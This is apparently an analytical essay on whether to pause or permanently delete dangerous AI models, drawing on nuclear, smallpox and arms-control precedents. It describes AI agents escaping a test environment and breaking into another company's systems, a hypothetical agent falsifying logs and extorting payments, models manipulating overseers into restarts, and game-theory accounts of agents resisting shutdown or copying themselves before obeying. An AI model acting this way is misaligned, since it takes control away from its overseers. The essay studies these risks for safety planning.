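Relying on operators is risky in the worst accidents because they may have too little time to act, or may make mistakes. In 1983, according to the NRC's later review, the agency's staff estimated that operators would have about 17 minutes to start the boron pumps if steam could still reach the plant's condenser, but only about two if it could not. The staff also held that nobody should rely on operators to act in the first ten minutes of an accident. The calculations behind the rule put the chance of operator error at between 5% and 50%.

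*Human Factors Review for Nuclear Power Plant Severe Accident Sequence Analysis* (1985), a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, was somewhat more encouraging. The researchers watched crews respond to failed scrams in a simulator and then ran a computer model of a crew 1,000 times. The simulated crews took 33.4 minutes on average to complete all the safety actions. If nobody did anything, the reactor's containment would fail after 36.8 minutes, and about 15% of the simulated crews took longer than that to finish. But crews would probably take the most urgent steps early, which would slow the accident and give them more time.

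Neither study separates operators' reluctance from the ordinary difficulty of the task. When a scram fails, operators must recognise an unfamiliar emergency and do several things at once. One of them, lowering the reactor's water level, contradicts their training for almost every other accident. Boron is also a backup, so operators would use it less often than a scram even if it were easy to undo.

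The reactor evidence therefore tells us more about designers than about operators. Designers automated the stop that was easy to undo and often left the expensive one to a person, as the activation threshold implies they should when evidence is weak. Waiting for a person causes delay in emergencies where minutes matter. This division of labour is not universal, since safety officials ended the 2017 test flight of a healthy Electron rocket after losing its data signal.

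### Seawater at Fukushima

When an earthquake struck Japan on March 11, 2011, the running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. But nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction ends, and the tsunami that followed disabled much of the equipment that removed this heat. Using seawater to cool the stopped reactors required the same kind of sacrifice as deleting an AI system, because the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, had to risk ruining its own reactors to limit the accident.

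Critics have accused TEPCO of hesitating for that reason and so contributing to the accident. TEPCO replies in *The Decision to Inject Seawater* that cooling was urgent and that seawater was the only conceivable choice if no fresh water was available. It says it decided to use seawater at Unit 1 even though this might leave the reactor inoperable. TEPCO has an obvious interest in giving this answer, which also doesn't settle how long the company should have kept looking for fresh water before giving up on the reactor.

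The Japanese government's investigators identified a different problem at Unit 3. *Wrap-up and Recommendations*, part of their final report, explains that staff manually shut off a high-pressure water injection system before preparing another source. The reactor then went without water for more than six hours. At Fukushima Daini, a sister plant that the tsunami also hit, staff generally checked that the alternative worked before switching to it. The order in which the Unit 3 staff acted is enough to explain the gap in water supply, without assuming that they feared ruining the reactor.

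Divided command may also cause delay, because a person willing to ruin a reactor by injecting seawater may still have to wait for somebody else to agree. *Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, the investigators' interim account, describes one emergency centre at the plant, under its superintendent Masao Yoshida, and another at head office in Tokyo. TEPCO itself treats the seawater injection as a chain-of-command issue.

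Fear of losing the reactors may have delayed seawater injection at Unit 1, but the findings on Unit 3 point to poor preparation. Fukushima therefore doesn't prove that officials will hesitate to delete a dangerous AI model, and they might not act promptly even if the stop were reversible.

### Harmless stops that nobody uses

People sometimes fail to use a stop even when stopping would do almost no harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a fatal accident at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Shortly before 5 a.m. on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes, and two pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

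Anyone may press an escalator's stop button, and staff can restart the escalator afterwards. A sudden stop can injure other riders, but that risk was small compared with the danger to a man being strangled. The riders may not have noticed the button, or may have assumed that somebody else would act. Reversibility removes one reason for hesitating, but it doesn't address either of these.

Perez also looked for missed stops in AI. He used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms, as it stood in May 2026. After setting aside 80 incidents to develop his method, he had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. They recorded what had stopped each system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance. He excluded 187 incidents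 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Perez judged that someone could have stopped it in 340 of those cases but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but someone would first have had to create the technology or the legal authority. A built-in technical cutoff stopped only 32 of the 241 systems that did stop. Companies, regulators, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the rest.

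The database behind the 80% figure consists mainly of things that went wrong, so a shutdown that prevented harm is less likely to appear in it. Perez also does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete. In 2016, for example, a security robot ran into a small child in a shopping mall and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez counts the incident as having no stop. For both reasons, the 80% figure is not the share of dangerous AI systems that people allow to keep running.

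The count of 340 unused stops is less certain than the total. The two language models agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Their agreement on feasibility scores 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, although Perez notes that this measure can understate agreement when most cases fall into one category. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the classification of five.

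Many of the stops Perez describes are reversible. Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. In 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence, after flight-control software had contributed to two crashes. Regulators could order the grounding so early partly because they could later lift it. But Perez did not sort the stops by whether anyone could undo them, so his study cannot show that operators prefer reversible ones.

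Authorities have also ordered companies to delete models, but with more time to comply. The US Federal Trade Commission found that the photo company Everalbum had trained a face-recognition model on users' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 it ordered the company to delete the resulting models within 90 days and confirm this in a sworn statement. The order was meant to stop Everalbum from benefiting from data it should not have used, so it could allow a delay that would make little sense in an emergency.

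The incidents are even weaker evidence about advanced AI agents. Only 120 of the 1,213 cases involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. Of these systems, 32% were stopped, compared with 18% of systems with no such autonomy. Perez judged that a stop was possible but missing in 35 cases involving autonomous systems, and in 30 of those the missing element was technical. But 23 of the 30 systems were vehicles or robots, and only six were software agents. These cases are little help in predicting how an AI company would respond to a powerful agent that it suspected of sabotage.

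### AI halts in the summer of 2026

The most informative halt of an advanced model may be Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026. According to Perez, the US government had ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could not identify which users were foreign nationals, so it cut off access for everyone. The government cited a method of bypassing the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities.

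While the models were unavailable, Anthropic trained a classifier to screen requests and block the bypass. It then restored access in stages and returned Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1, ending a 19-day halt. The government and the company never had to agree on whether the order was justified, because Anthropic could fix the problem and turn the models back on. If the government had ordered the models deleted on the same evidence, that dispute would have mattered far more.

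At about the same time, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, and released it in early July. The government relied on voluntary agreements rather than a formal power to prohibit the release. A company may find it easier to comply with a weakly supported request when it loses only a few weeks of sales.

A stop can also be useful before anyone understands the threat. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it by cutting off the agents' access, without knowing where they came from or having to decide what should happen to their model. Four days later, OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents.

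These cases show that companies and governments will halt AI activity on incomplete evidence when they expect they can resume it, but not that resuming it was safe. Companies lose money while a model is unavailable, which gives them a strong incentive to see a problem as fixed.

### Rehearsing a shutdown

An operator can practise a reversible stop on the real system. After Browns Ferry, the NRC ordered two scrams (emergency shutdowns) at every operating General Electric boiling-water reactor within 20 days, one manual and one automatic. The reactors had to be at normal temperature and pressure, with more than half of their rods fully withdrawn. Staff timed the rods and valves, measured how quickly the pipes filled and drained, and compared the results with earlier ones. This tested the whole stop under realistic conditions, and staff could restart the reactor afterwards.

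Crews can test boron pumps and practise the decision to use them in a simulator, as they did for the Oak Ridge study. But injecting boron into a working reactor for practice would be expensive, and injecting seawater would make no sense. Deletion, too, can be rehearsed only in part. An AI company could place copies of a worthless model throughout its data centres, order its staff to delete them, and then search for any they missed. This would test the company's records and procedures well, but it would not show whether an employee had an unrecorded copy of the valuable model, or whether officials would be willing to destroy that model.

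Few organisations seem to have tested even reversible stops. In a Kiteworks survey reported by ITPro, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, which is a reason for some caution about the exact figure.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not comply. Finding out that a switch does not work is worth ten minutes of downtime a year. Some drills should last long enough for customers to use their backup systems, because a hospital may be able to postpone work for five minutes but not for two days. Drills should also include the restart, because an operator who doubts that a service will come back has a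 reason not to stop it.

Drills are better at finding faults than at proving that none exist. Unit 3 at Browns Ferry had scrammed on June 7, 1980, three weeks before its rods stuck, and the pipes had filled at a normal speed in all 12 earlier scrams that inspectors reviewed. A shutdown switch that fails one time in ten still has about a 12% chance of passing 20 drills in a row, which would take ten years at two drills a year. An operator therefore needs to inspect the parts as well as test the switch, and to repeat both whenever the system changes.

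### Falling back to a weaker model

Halting a model is less disruptive if another system can take over its work. The replacement might be an older version of the same model, a smaller model or a person. Some products already switch models for individual requests. When Anthropic released Fable 5, its classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. An operator could prepare to divert all of a suspect model's requests in the same way, although customers would first need to check that their software worked with the replacement.

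Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that pausing a safe system causes a loss of 1 unit every two weeks. If an older model can do 80% of the work during the pause, the loss falls to 0.2 units. A 1% suspicion would then justify a pause of about 90 weeks instead of 18. The operator could halt the system sooner, and investigators would be under less pressure to finish.

This works only if the replacement does not share the problem. An older model trained on much of the same data may have the same hidden flaw, and a model from the same company may become unavailable at the same time. In June, a customer who had kept Mythos 5 as a backup for Fable 5 would have lost both. ITPro's sources recommend that organisations list the processes that depend on each model and find alternatives from other providers. Organisations should also test the alternative before they need it, as staff at Fukushima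 Daini did with their water supply and staff at Unit 3 of Fukushima Daiichi did not.

A good fallback also reduces the loss from deleting a system. In the illustration, deleting a safe system causes a loss of 100 units. If all of that is lost service and an older model can replace 80% of it, the loss falls to 20 units. With a pause that prevents 90% of the harm, deletion then becomes the better choice when the probability of danger exceeds about 17%, rather than 50%. The real threshold would be higher, because deletion would also destroy investigators' evidence.

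## The case for a shutdown that cannot be undone

Defenders of permanent shutdown can accept that deleting a safe AI model is a serious loss. They argue that a dangerous model remains a threat as long as it exists, even when switched off. Someone may restart it too soon or steal it. A rival company or country may refuse to believe that the model's owner has given it up.

### Restarting too soon

A company loses money every day that a model is off, and its managers usually decide when to turn it back on. Users can also press for its return, as they did with GPT-4o, and a dangerous model could be just as popular. A government might want a paused model back because a rival country is running a similar one.

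The model might also help bring about its restart. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) considers why a developer might fail to stop a system that has escaped its control. The developer may be unable to act, or unwilling to for commercial or legal reasons. The system may have turned the developer's monitoring against the developer, or people may not agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. A capable system could cause any of these failures by persuading, deceiving or coercing the people in charge. The paper is about stopping a system, but a restart depends on many of the same people. A paused model cannot talk to anyone, but investigators have to run it to test it, and it might use those tests to appear safe.

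Deletion would remove the temptation to restart the system, much as a smoker who decides to quit might throw away the packet. But the smoker can still buy more cigarettes, and the company can still train another model.

A bigger problem is that pressure to restart a model is also pressure not to delete it. A company unwilling to keep a profitable model off for a month is unlikely to destroy it. Permanent deletion helps only when today's decision-makers are more resolute than later ones will be, as might happen just after a disaster. Even then, they could transfer the restart decision from the company to several independent bodies. That would also be safer than deletion if the model is manipulative, because a system that can talk officials into restarting it might also talk them into deleting another model that was monitoring it. If officials notice that a restart was a mistake, they can at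 least pause the model again.

### Fifty years in storage

Theft is a better argument for deletion, because a thief doesn't need the owner's agreement and small risks add up over time. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that someone steals a stored model or wrongly restarts it. The chance of getting through 50 years without either happening is 0.995^50, or about 78%, which leaves about a 22% chance that the model is stolen or wrongly restarted at least once.

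The table shows how the yearly risk affects the choice between storing a model and deleting it, using the same illustrative losses as before. In this example, investigators soon clear a safe model, so pausing it loses 1 unit and deleting it loses 100. A dangerous model stays in storage for 50 years and does 1,000 units of harm if it gets out.

| Yearly chance of theft or wrongful restart | Chance over 10 years | Chance over 50 years | Probability of danger above which deletion is better |
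|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 22% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 67% |
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 80% |

In the earlier example, a model that had set off an alarm and then failed an investigation had about a 65% chance of being dangerous. The operator should delete that model if the yearly risk of theft is 0.5%, but keep it if the risk is 0.1%. Nobody could measure the risk that precisely, because even at 1% a year, a storage site would have a 61% chance of going 50 years without a theft.

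The table also treats a stolen copy as equally dangerous in its first year and its fiftieth. But a model that is unusually good at hacking is dangerous mainly while defenders lack anything comparable. Once they have similar models and have fixed the flaws it could find, a thief gains much less by stealing it. With a yearly risk of 0.5%, if the possible harm halved every year, the expected harm from storing a dangerous model for 50 years would fall from about 222 units to about 10, and the threshold for deletion would rise from 31% to 91%.

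A model that could help someone design a pathogen might remain a threat for decades, as the smallpox virus has.

### The smallpox stocks

Governments have argued for 30 years about whether to destroy the last known samples of smallpox. The disease killed up to 500 million people in the twentieth century, according to *Should Remaining Stockpiles of Smallpox Virus (Variola) Be Destroyed?* (Weinstein, 2011). The World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980. The remaining official stocks are about 450 samples at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and about 150 at a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

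In 1996 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, decided that the laboratories should destroy the virus in June 1999, according to WHO. The Assembly has put this off ever since. In 2011 it agreed to a fifth postponement, of three years, according to CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011). Several countries, mainly developing ones, had wanted immediate destruction, while the United States had proposed keeping the virus for at least five more years. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* reports that the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus in 2024 and plans another review by 2029. A WHO progress report describes the 2024 meeting more cautiously, saying that member states "noted" that research should continue.

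The Assembly kept destruction as its goal in 2011 but wanted to finish crucial research first, and that condition has proved hard to meet. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* (Lane, 2011) reports that scientists had by then largely completed the programme that WHO agreed in 1999. In 2018 American regulators approved tecovirimat, the first drug for smallpox. According to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019), most of its scientific advisers then thought that vaccine research no longer required live virus, beyond studies already under way. They disagreed about diagnostic tests, but most still wanted live virus for drug research, partly to develop a second drug that worked differently. By late 2024 the advisers had seen early evidence that tecovirimat could stop working in a few patients with mpox, a related disease, which made a second drug more valuable.

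These are good reasons, but there is always more to learn about a virus, so a promise to destroy it after the important research is finished lets its owners keep it indefinitely. Each postponement adds only a few years of risk, which seems small compared with the benefit of the next study. An AI company that promised to delete a model once researchers had finished with it could delay in the same way.

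In 2011, Iran led the case for destroying the smallpox stocks, arguing that the virus could fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could develop vaccines and drugs without it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011). Lane adds that hostile states might use the American and Russian stocks to justify their own biological weapons, and that if the official stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case of smallpox was deliberate.

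Weinstein objects that destroying the official stocks would provide "only an illusion of safety". He considers an epidemic from those stocks extremely unlikely, and he worries that terrorists or hostile states may already have stolen samples. Destruction would also end research on the live virus, which he thinks could teach scientists about the human immune system. He admits that nobody knows what role, if any, the virus would play in future research, so his argument is almost entirely about the value of keeping the option to study it.

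WHO inspects both laboratories every two years, and WHO (2026) found nothing at Atlanta this spring that needed immediate correction. But even a perfect record since 1980 would be weak evidence that the long-term risk is low. If the yearly chance of a theft were 0.5%, there would be a 79% chance of no theft in 46 years.

Destroying every sample of smallpox would be hard. In 2014, staff at the US National Institutes of Health found 16 forgotten vials in a refrigerator, and six contained live smallpox virus. If the official stocks had already been destroyed and one of those vials had leaked, people following Lane's reasoning would have blamed a deliberate attack. Yet Iran, which pressed for destruction, objected in 2011 to a rule requiring every country to report its stocks, according to an American official quoted by CIDRAP News. Seven other countries supported the objection. Without such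 reports, nobody could know whether other stocks would remain after the official ones were destroyed.

### What the horsepox experiment changed

The Canadian virologist David Evans and his colleagues made destruction less useful by building a related virus, horsepox, from synthetic DNA. They told WHO's advisers about it in 2016 and published it in January 2018. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* explains that experts had thought this infeasible because such viruses have very large genomes with hairpin-like structures that are hard to produce. Many molecular biologists could follow Evans's method. Horsepox is not a significant disease in humans, as DiEuliis and Gronvall (2018) point out in *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, but the same approach would probably work for smallpox.

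Weinstein and Lane had expected in 2011 that a laboratory could recreate smallpox. The horsepox experiment made that possibility much harder to dismiss. Destroying the official stocks would now prevent theft from two laboratories but would not stop someone from making the virus. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*, a 2022 review, concludes from this and from the forgotten vials that destruction would be "pointless". That seems too strong. Stealing the virus may still be easier than making it, so preventing theft would have some value.

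Synthesis also weakens the case for keeping the virus, because scientists lose less by destroying a virus they can rebuild. WHO's rules currently forbid making live smallpox virus from DNA, but WHO could change them if a serious need arose. The main permanent loss would be strains that nobody had sequenced. The horsepox experiment therefore reduced both the benefit and the drawback of destroying the virus, and it isn't obvious which it reduced more.

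If a developer can replace a deleted AI model by training it again, deleting it loses less, but other people may be able to train it too. The developer's staff still know how they built it, and they can take that knowledge to another employer.

After the horsepox experiment, American officials and DNA manufacturers considered how to strengthen checks on customers' orders. The knowledge was already public, so they were trying to control the materials. The closest equivalent for AI is controlling chips. Barnett and colleagues also list ways to control the knowledge, such as tracking important researchers and banning some lines of research. These measures would intrude on far more people than deleting a file, but without them the capability may soon return.

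### Promises to rivals

Permanently deleting a model can be useful even if its weights could be stored with perfect security. Suppose two countries agree to stop using a dangerous military model. If both keep the weights, either could resume within hours, and each has reason to fear that the other will. Deletion by both would force a country that wants to cheat to spend months retraining the model, which the other might notice.

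Arms-control negotiators have tried to solve a similar problem. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries with nuclear weapons agreed to pursue disarmament, and the other members agreed not to acquire any. A review conference in 2000 adopted 13 practical steps, the fifth of which called for "the principle of irreversibility to apply to nuclear disarmament" and related arms control. The idea had come up at the 1995 conference, according to *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament* (2025), a study from VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna. But the treaty does not mention the principle, as noted in a working paper for a later review conference.

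The members have never agreed on what irreversibility means. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2022), a report on a conference supported by the British and Norwegian governments, found no common definition. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2024) still called the principle underdeveloped. One difficulty is that a country that dismantles its bombs still has scientists who know how to make them. In practice, irreversibility depends on how long rebuilding would take and how visible it would be.

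The best-known example of verified destruction is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty, and each side had sent inspectors to watch the other. The destruction was only partial, because the treaty allowed both sides to remove the nuclear warheads and guidance systems first. Destroying the missiles was still a serious commitment, because neither side could easily rebuild a force of that size in secret.

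A country would find it hard to prove that it had given up an AI model, because anyone with access to the weights can copy them. It could delete the model in front of foreign inspectors and keep another copy on a few drives in a locked office. Inspectors could compute a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code derived from a file's contents, to check that the deleted file really was the model, but they could not check that it was the only copy. The same problem arose in 2014, when South Africa destroyed its stored fragments of smallpox DNA in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. The witnesses could confirm that those fragments were destroyed, but they had to trust South Africa that it had kept no others.

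A rival country that cannot check for hidden copies has little more reason to trust a deletion than a pause. An honest country therefore loses its model and gains little credibility, while a dishonest one loses nothing because it has kept a copy.

Promises about hardware are easier to check. Barnett and colleagues suggest that countries could shut down chip factories and use satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that the factories stay shut, and they see no technological obstacle to doing so. A closed factory can reopen, so the promise is not permanent, but other countries would have time to notice and respond. Barnett and colleagues also want any halt to preserve AI's benefits and to be reversible once safety is assured.

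Deletion would be more convincing if a model could run only on particular chips. Inspectors could then destroy those chips, and any hidden copies would be useless. Barnett and colleagues put this idea in their lowest category of readiness, for technologies without working prototypes.

### Sealing under divided keys

Sealing a model can provide most of the protection against theft and early restarts that deletion does, without destroying the model. The operator encrypts the weights and splits the key among several independent parties, so that a set number of them must combine their shares to decrypt the weights. The operator then deletes every unencrypted copy that it knows of. A thief who takes the encrypted file cannot run the model without enough shares of the key. The company's managers cannot restart it alone either, even under heavy financial pressure.

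Suppose that sealing reduces the yearly chance of theft or wrongful restart from 0.5% to 0.05%. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such event falls from 22% to 2.5%. In the illustrative table, the probability of danger needed to justify deletion then rises from 31% to 80%, so the operator would keep the model with a 65% chance of being dangerous instead of deleting it.

That tenfold reduction is an assumption. Barnett and colleagues think that protecting weights from theft still takes significant effort in practice. Investigators also have to decrypt the model to run it, which gives a thief a chance to steal it. They should decrypt it only on isolated machines and delete the unencrypted copy afterwards. A government might force several key-holders to cooperate, so some should be in other countries.

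A rival could even hold part of the key to a sealed model, which would let it veto a restart. But it would still have to trust that there was no unencrypted copy elsewhere, just as it would if the model had been deleted.

### Evidence that deletion destroys

The model may be the best evidence of what went wrong, particularly if its records are unreliable. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical AI agent that breaks into a few hundred organisations while sending its owner falsified logs. Investigators could use that agent's weights to check the logs against its actual behaviour. If they deleted the weights and kept the logs, they would lose that evidence and be left with false records.

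The original can also help investigators find other copies. Barnett and colleagues suggest that watermarks and tools for detecting AI-written text might help locate a system that has spread. Investigators who still have the model can study how it writes and which computers it tries to enter, then look for the same patterns elsewhere. A saved fingerprint of the weights would be a poor substitute because it would not match a copy in which someone had changed even one weight.

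WHO's account of the forgotten smallpox vials shows a sensible order of work. Staff moved the vials securely to the official laboratory in Atlanta and tested them. Scientists sequenced the full genomes of the six live samples and found one previously unknown strain. They destroyed the samples only after sequencing them, in front of witnesses.

An AI developer could similarly run every test it could think of before deleting a model. But this would preserve less than the smallpox scientists did, because a full genome sequence may be enough to rebuild a virus, while test results are not enough to rebuild a model. The test results are therefore safer to keep but less useful.

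### Copies on other people's hardware

The argument changes when a copy of a model is running on hardware its developer does not control. In Colgan and colleagues' scenario, the developer licenses its model to a medium-sized company, which adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in rented data centre space. The developer cannot switch the agent off. The agent creates its own login credentials, so nobody has a full list of the systems it can enter, and it extorts payments that it describes as consulting fees.

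Erasing this copy permanently ends the instance but not the model, because the developer still has the original weights. It destroys the company's adapted version and anything the agent had stored, such as the credentials it was using. If possible, investigators should therefore disconnect the machine, make a sealed copy of its contents and then erase it.

Erasing such a copy requires much weaker evidence than deleting the model, because so little is lost. Suppose a pause would prevent 90% of a possible harm of 1,000 units. If erasing a harmless copy loses 2 units and pausing it loses 1, erasing is better once the probability of danger exceeds about 1%, compared with the earlier threshold of 50% for deleting the whole model.

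A pause is also less reliable here. Cutting the electricity to a computer leaves the weights on its drives, so the computer's owner can start the agent again. It may not even stop the computer. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. They conclude that US officials could not legally cut the power fast enough, and that going through the courts would be more realistic if private companies refused to act.

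A shutdown needs to be fast because the agent may move. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so an escaped copy could use many smaller, less visible sites. Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device. If an agent can copy itself faster than investigators can find it, erasing one copy achieves little. The original then becomes more valuable because investigators can study it to learn how to find and stop the rest.

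### When deletion would be justified

Deleting a whole model could still be the right choice, but only if four conditions all held. The operator must have good reason to think that a pause would fail, even with the weights sealed. Deletion must reach enough copies to reduce the danger substantially. Investigators must already have saved, in another form, the evidence they need. The probability that the model is dangerous must be high enough to make deletion better than a pause.

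The four conditions are hard to meet together. If thieves can easily reach the weights, they may already have taken them, and deletion would come too late. Strong evidence of danger takes time to collect, and the pause has to hold while investigators collect it. The conditions are easiest to meet when investigators have already studied a model thoroughly and its storage suddenly becomes unsafe.

Suppose attackers are about to seize the only building that holds a model, and that, based on tests, the model has a 65% chance of being dangerous. Leaving the model sealed would prevent half of the 1,000 units of possible harm, while deleting it would prevent 95%. Deletion is then better if the chance of danger is above about 18%, so the operator should delete the model.

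But suppose there is also a 90% chance that the attackers copied the weights last week. If they did, deletion prevents no more harm than sealing. The expected advantage of deletion therefore falls to a tenth, and the threshold rises to about 69%. At 65%, the operator should keep the model and move a copy somewhere safe, because investigators will probably need it to understand what the attackers have.

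## What permanent shutdown means for the system being stopped

A model in storage cannot influence what happens to it, but a running AI agent may be able to predict that someone is about to stop it, and it may respond differently to a pause than to deletion. Deletion could also wrong the system if the system has interests of its own.

People usually expect an AI system to resist shutdown because being switched off would stop it from achieving its objective, not because it would fear death. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine whose objective is to fetch coffee. The machine will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off switch helps it to fetch the coffee. The same is true of nearly any other objective, including curing cancer.

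### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would leave its off switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot is considering an action that may be good or bad for a person. It can act without asking, switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or defer, which means telling the person its plan and letting her either allow the action or switch the robot off. The robot aims to do whatever is good for her, but it isn't sure what that is.

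If the person always judges correctly, the robot never does worse by deferring. She will stop the action only if it is bad for her, and then the robot has no reason to take it either. This holds even if the robot is almost certain that the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse. The same theorem explains why option value cannot be negative.

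People make mistakes, so it matters whether a shutdown can be undone. Suppose the system's action has a 90% chance of gaining 10 units and a 10% chance of losing 20. The person overseeing it misjudges the action 20% of the time, whether it is good or bad.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 | 7 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |
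| Defers, and a mistaken shutdown is permanent | 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 | 6.8 |
| Defers, and someone corrects a mistaken shutdown at a cost of 1 | 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 9) − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 | 8.42 |

The robot defers to a person who errs up to about 69% of the time if someone can correct a mistaken shutdown, but only to a person who errs less than about 18% of the time if shutdown is permanent. For a person whose error rate is between those two figures, the robot should defer when shutdown is correctable and act without asking when it is permanent, even though its aim and the person's judgement are the same in both cases.

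The last row adds a restart to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, which ends after one decision. The value in that row holds only if reviewers notice every mistaken shutdown and never restart a robot that the person was right to stop. If they wrongly restart such a robot 20% of the time, and each wrongful restart loses 21 units (20 from harm and 1 from the restart), deferring is worth 8.08 instead of 8.42, which is still better than acting without asking.

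Wrongful restarts matter more when the possible harm is larger. If the bad action would lose more than about 100 units instead of 20, the person would be better off with a permanent shutdown than with reviewers who restart one bad robot in five. The robot would also accept a permanent shutdown in that case, because it prefers deferring to acting whenever the bad action would lose more than 22.5 units. So in this game, the robot evades a permanent shutdown only when it expects its own mistakes to be fairly small.

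The result also depends on how people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person errs less often when more is at stake. By their formula, someone who wrongly stops the good action 20% of the time would wrongly allow the bad one only about 6% of the time, because twice as much is at stake. With permanent shutdown, deferring is then worth 7.08 units, slightly more than acting. Permanence therefore doesn't always lead the robot to bypass the person, but she can make far fewer mistakes before it does.

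### When the robot's beliefs are wrong

A robot that is certain what the person wants will defer only if she never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch. The car is right to be confident, but an overconfident robot would use the same reasoning to ignore a competent adult. Designers cannot solve this just by making every robot very unsure of itself, because that would make the robots less useful. *The Off-Switch Game* made specific assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the person's errors. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removed these assumptions and found that the robot's choice still depends on only five statistics.

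Programming errors are a more serious problem. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that mistakes in a robot's model of what people value can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. The robot obeys because it treats the command as evidence about which actions are valuable, and a faulty model can make the command seem uninformative. Carey prefers systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

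The person is also the robot's only source of information in the game. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide whether to act. An AI agent with access to the internet has many such sources.

An agent that obeys a shutdown instruction may not have stopped completely. *Human Control* (2023) separates the system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, and counts the system as shut down only if any subagents have stopped too. Its model also includes an earlier decision by the system that can affect what the human does. For example, an agent could start a copy of itself on another computer, then obey promptly when told to stop.

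### Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's reply

The philosopher Elliott Thornley published a more pessimistic result in 2024, which Thorstad (2026) sets out and then criticises in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In Thornley's setup, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone will press it. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent and don't depend on which other options are available. He also assumes that the agent prefers a higher chance of a better outcome, doesn't mind moving probability between outcomes it ranks equally, and plans by working out what it would do later and reasoning backwards. It cares about tampering with the button only because of the results.

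Under these six assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what would happen without a press, and will press the button itself if it prefers what would happen after one. Many agents could presumably achieve more by staying on, so many would resist shutdown.

This theorem still applies when shutdown is reversible, because it depends on which outcome the agent prefers, not how strongly. An agent that would lose only a day's work to a pause still prefers to avoid it. The strength of the preference matters only if tampering has a downside for the agent. Suppose an agent can do 100 units of work if it stays on, 99 if someone pauses it briefly, and none if someone deletes it. There is a 50% chance that someone will press the button, and preventing this would take effort that could have produced 5 units of work. Preventing deletion saves 50 units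 on average, but preventing a pause saves only half a unit, so the agent would resist deletion and accept the pause.

A developer could use this by keeping pauses short and making the button hard to reach. But that may not be enough if the developer intends to retrain the agent during the pause. If the agent expects to come back with different goals, the pause may be as bad for its present goals as deletion.

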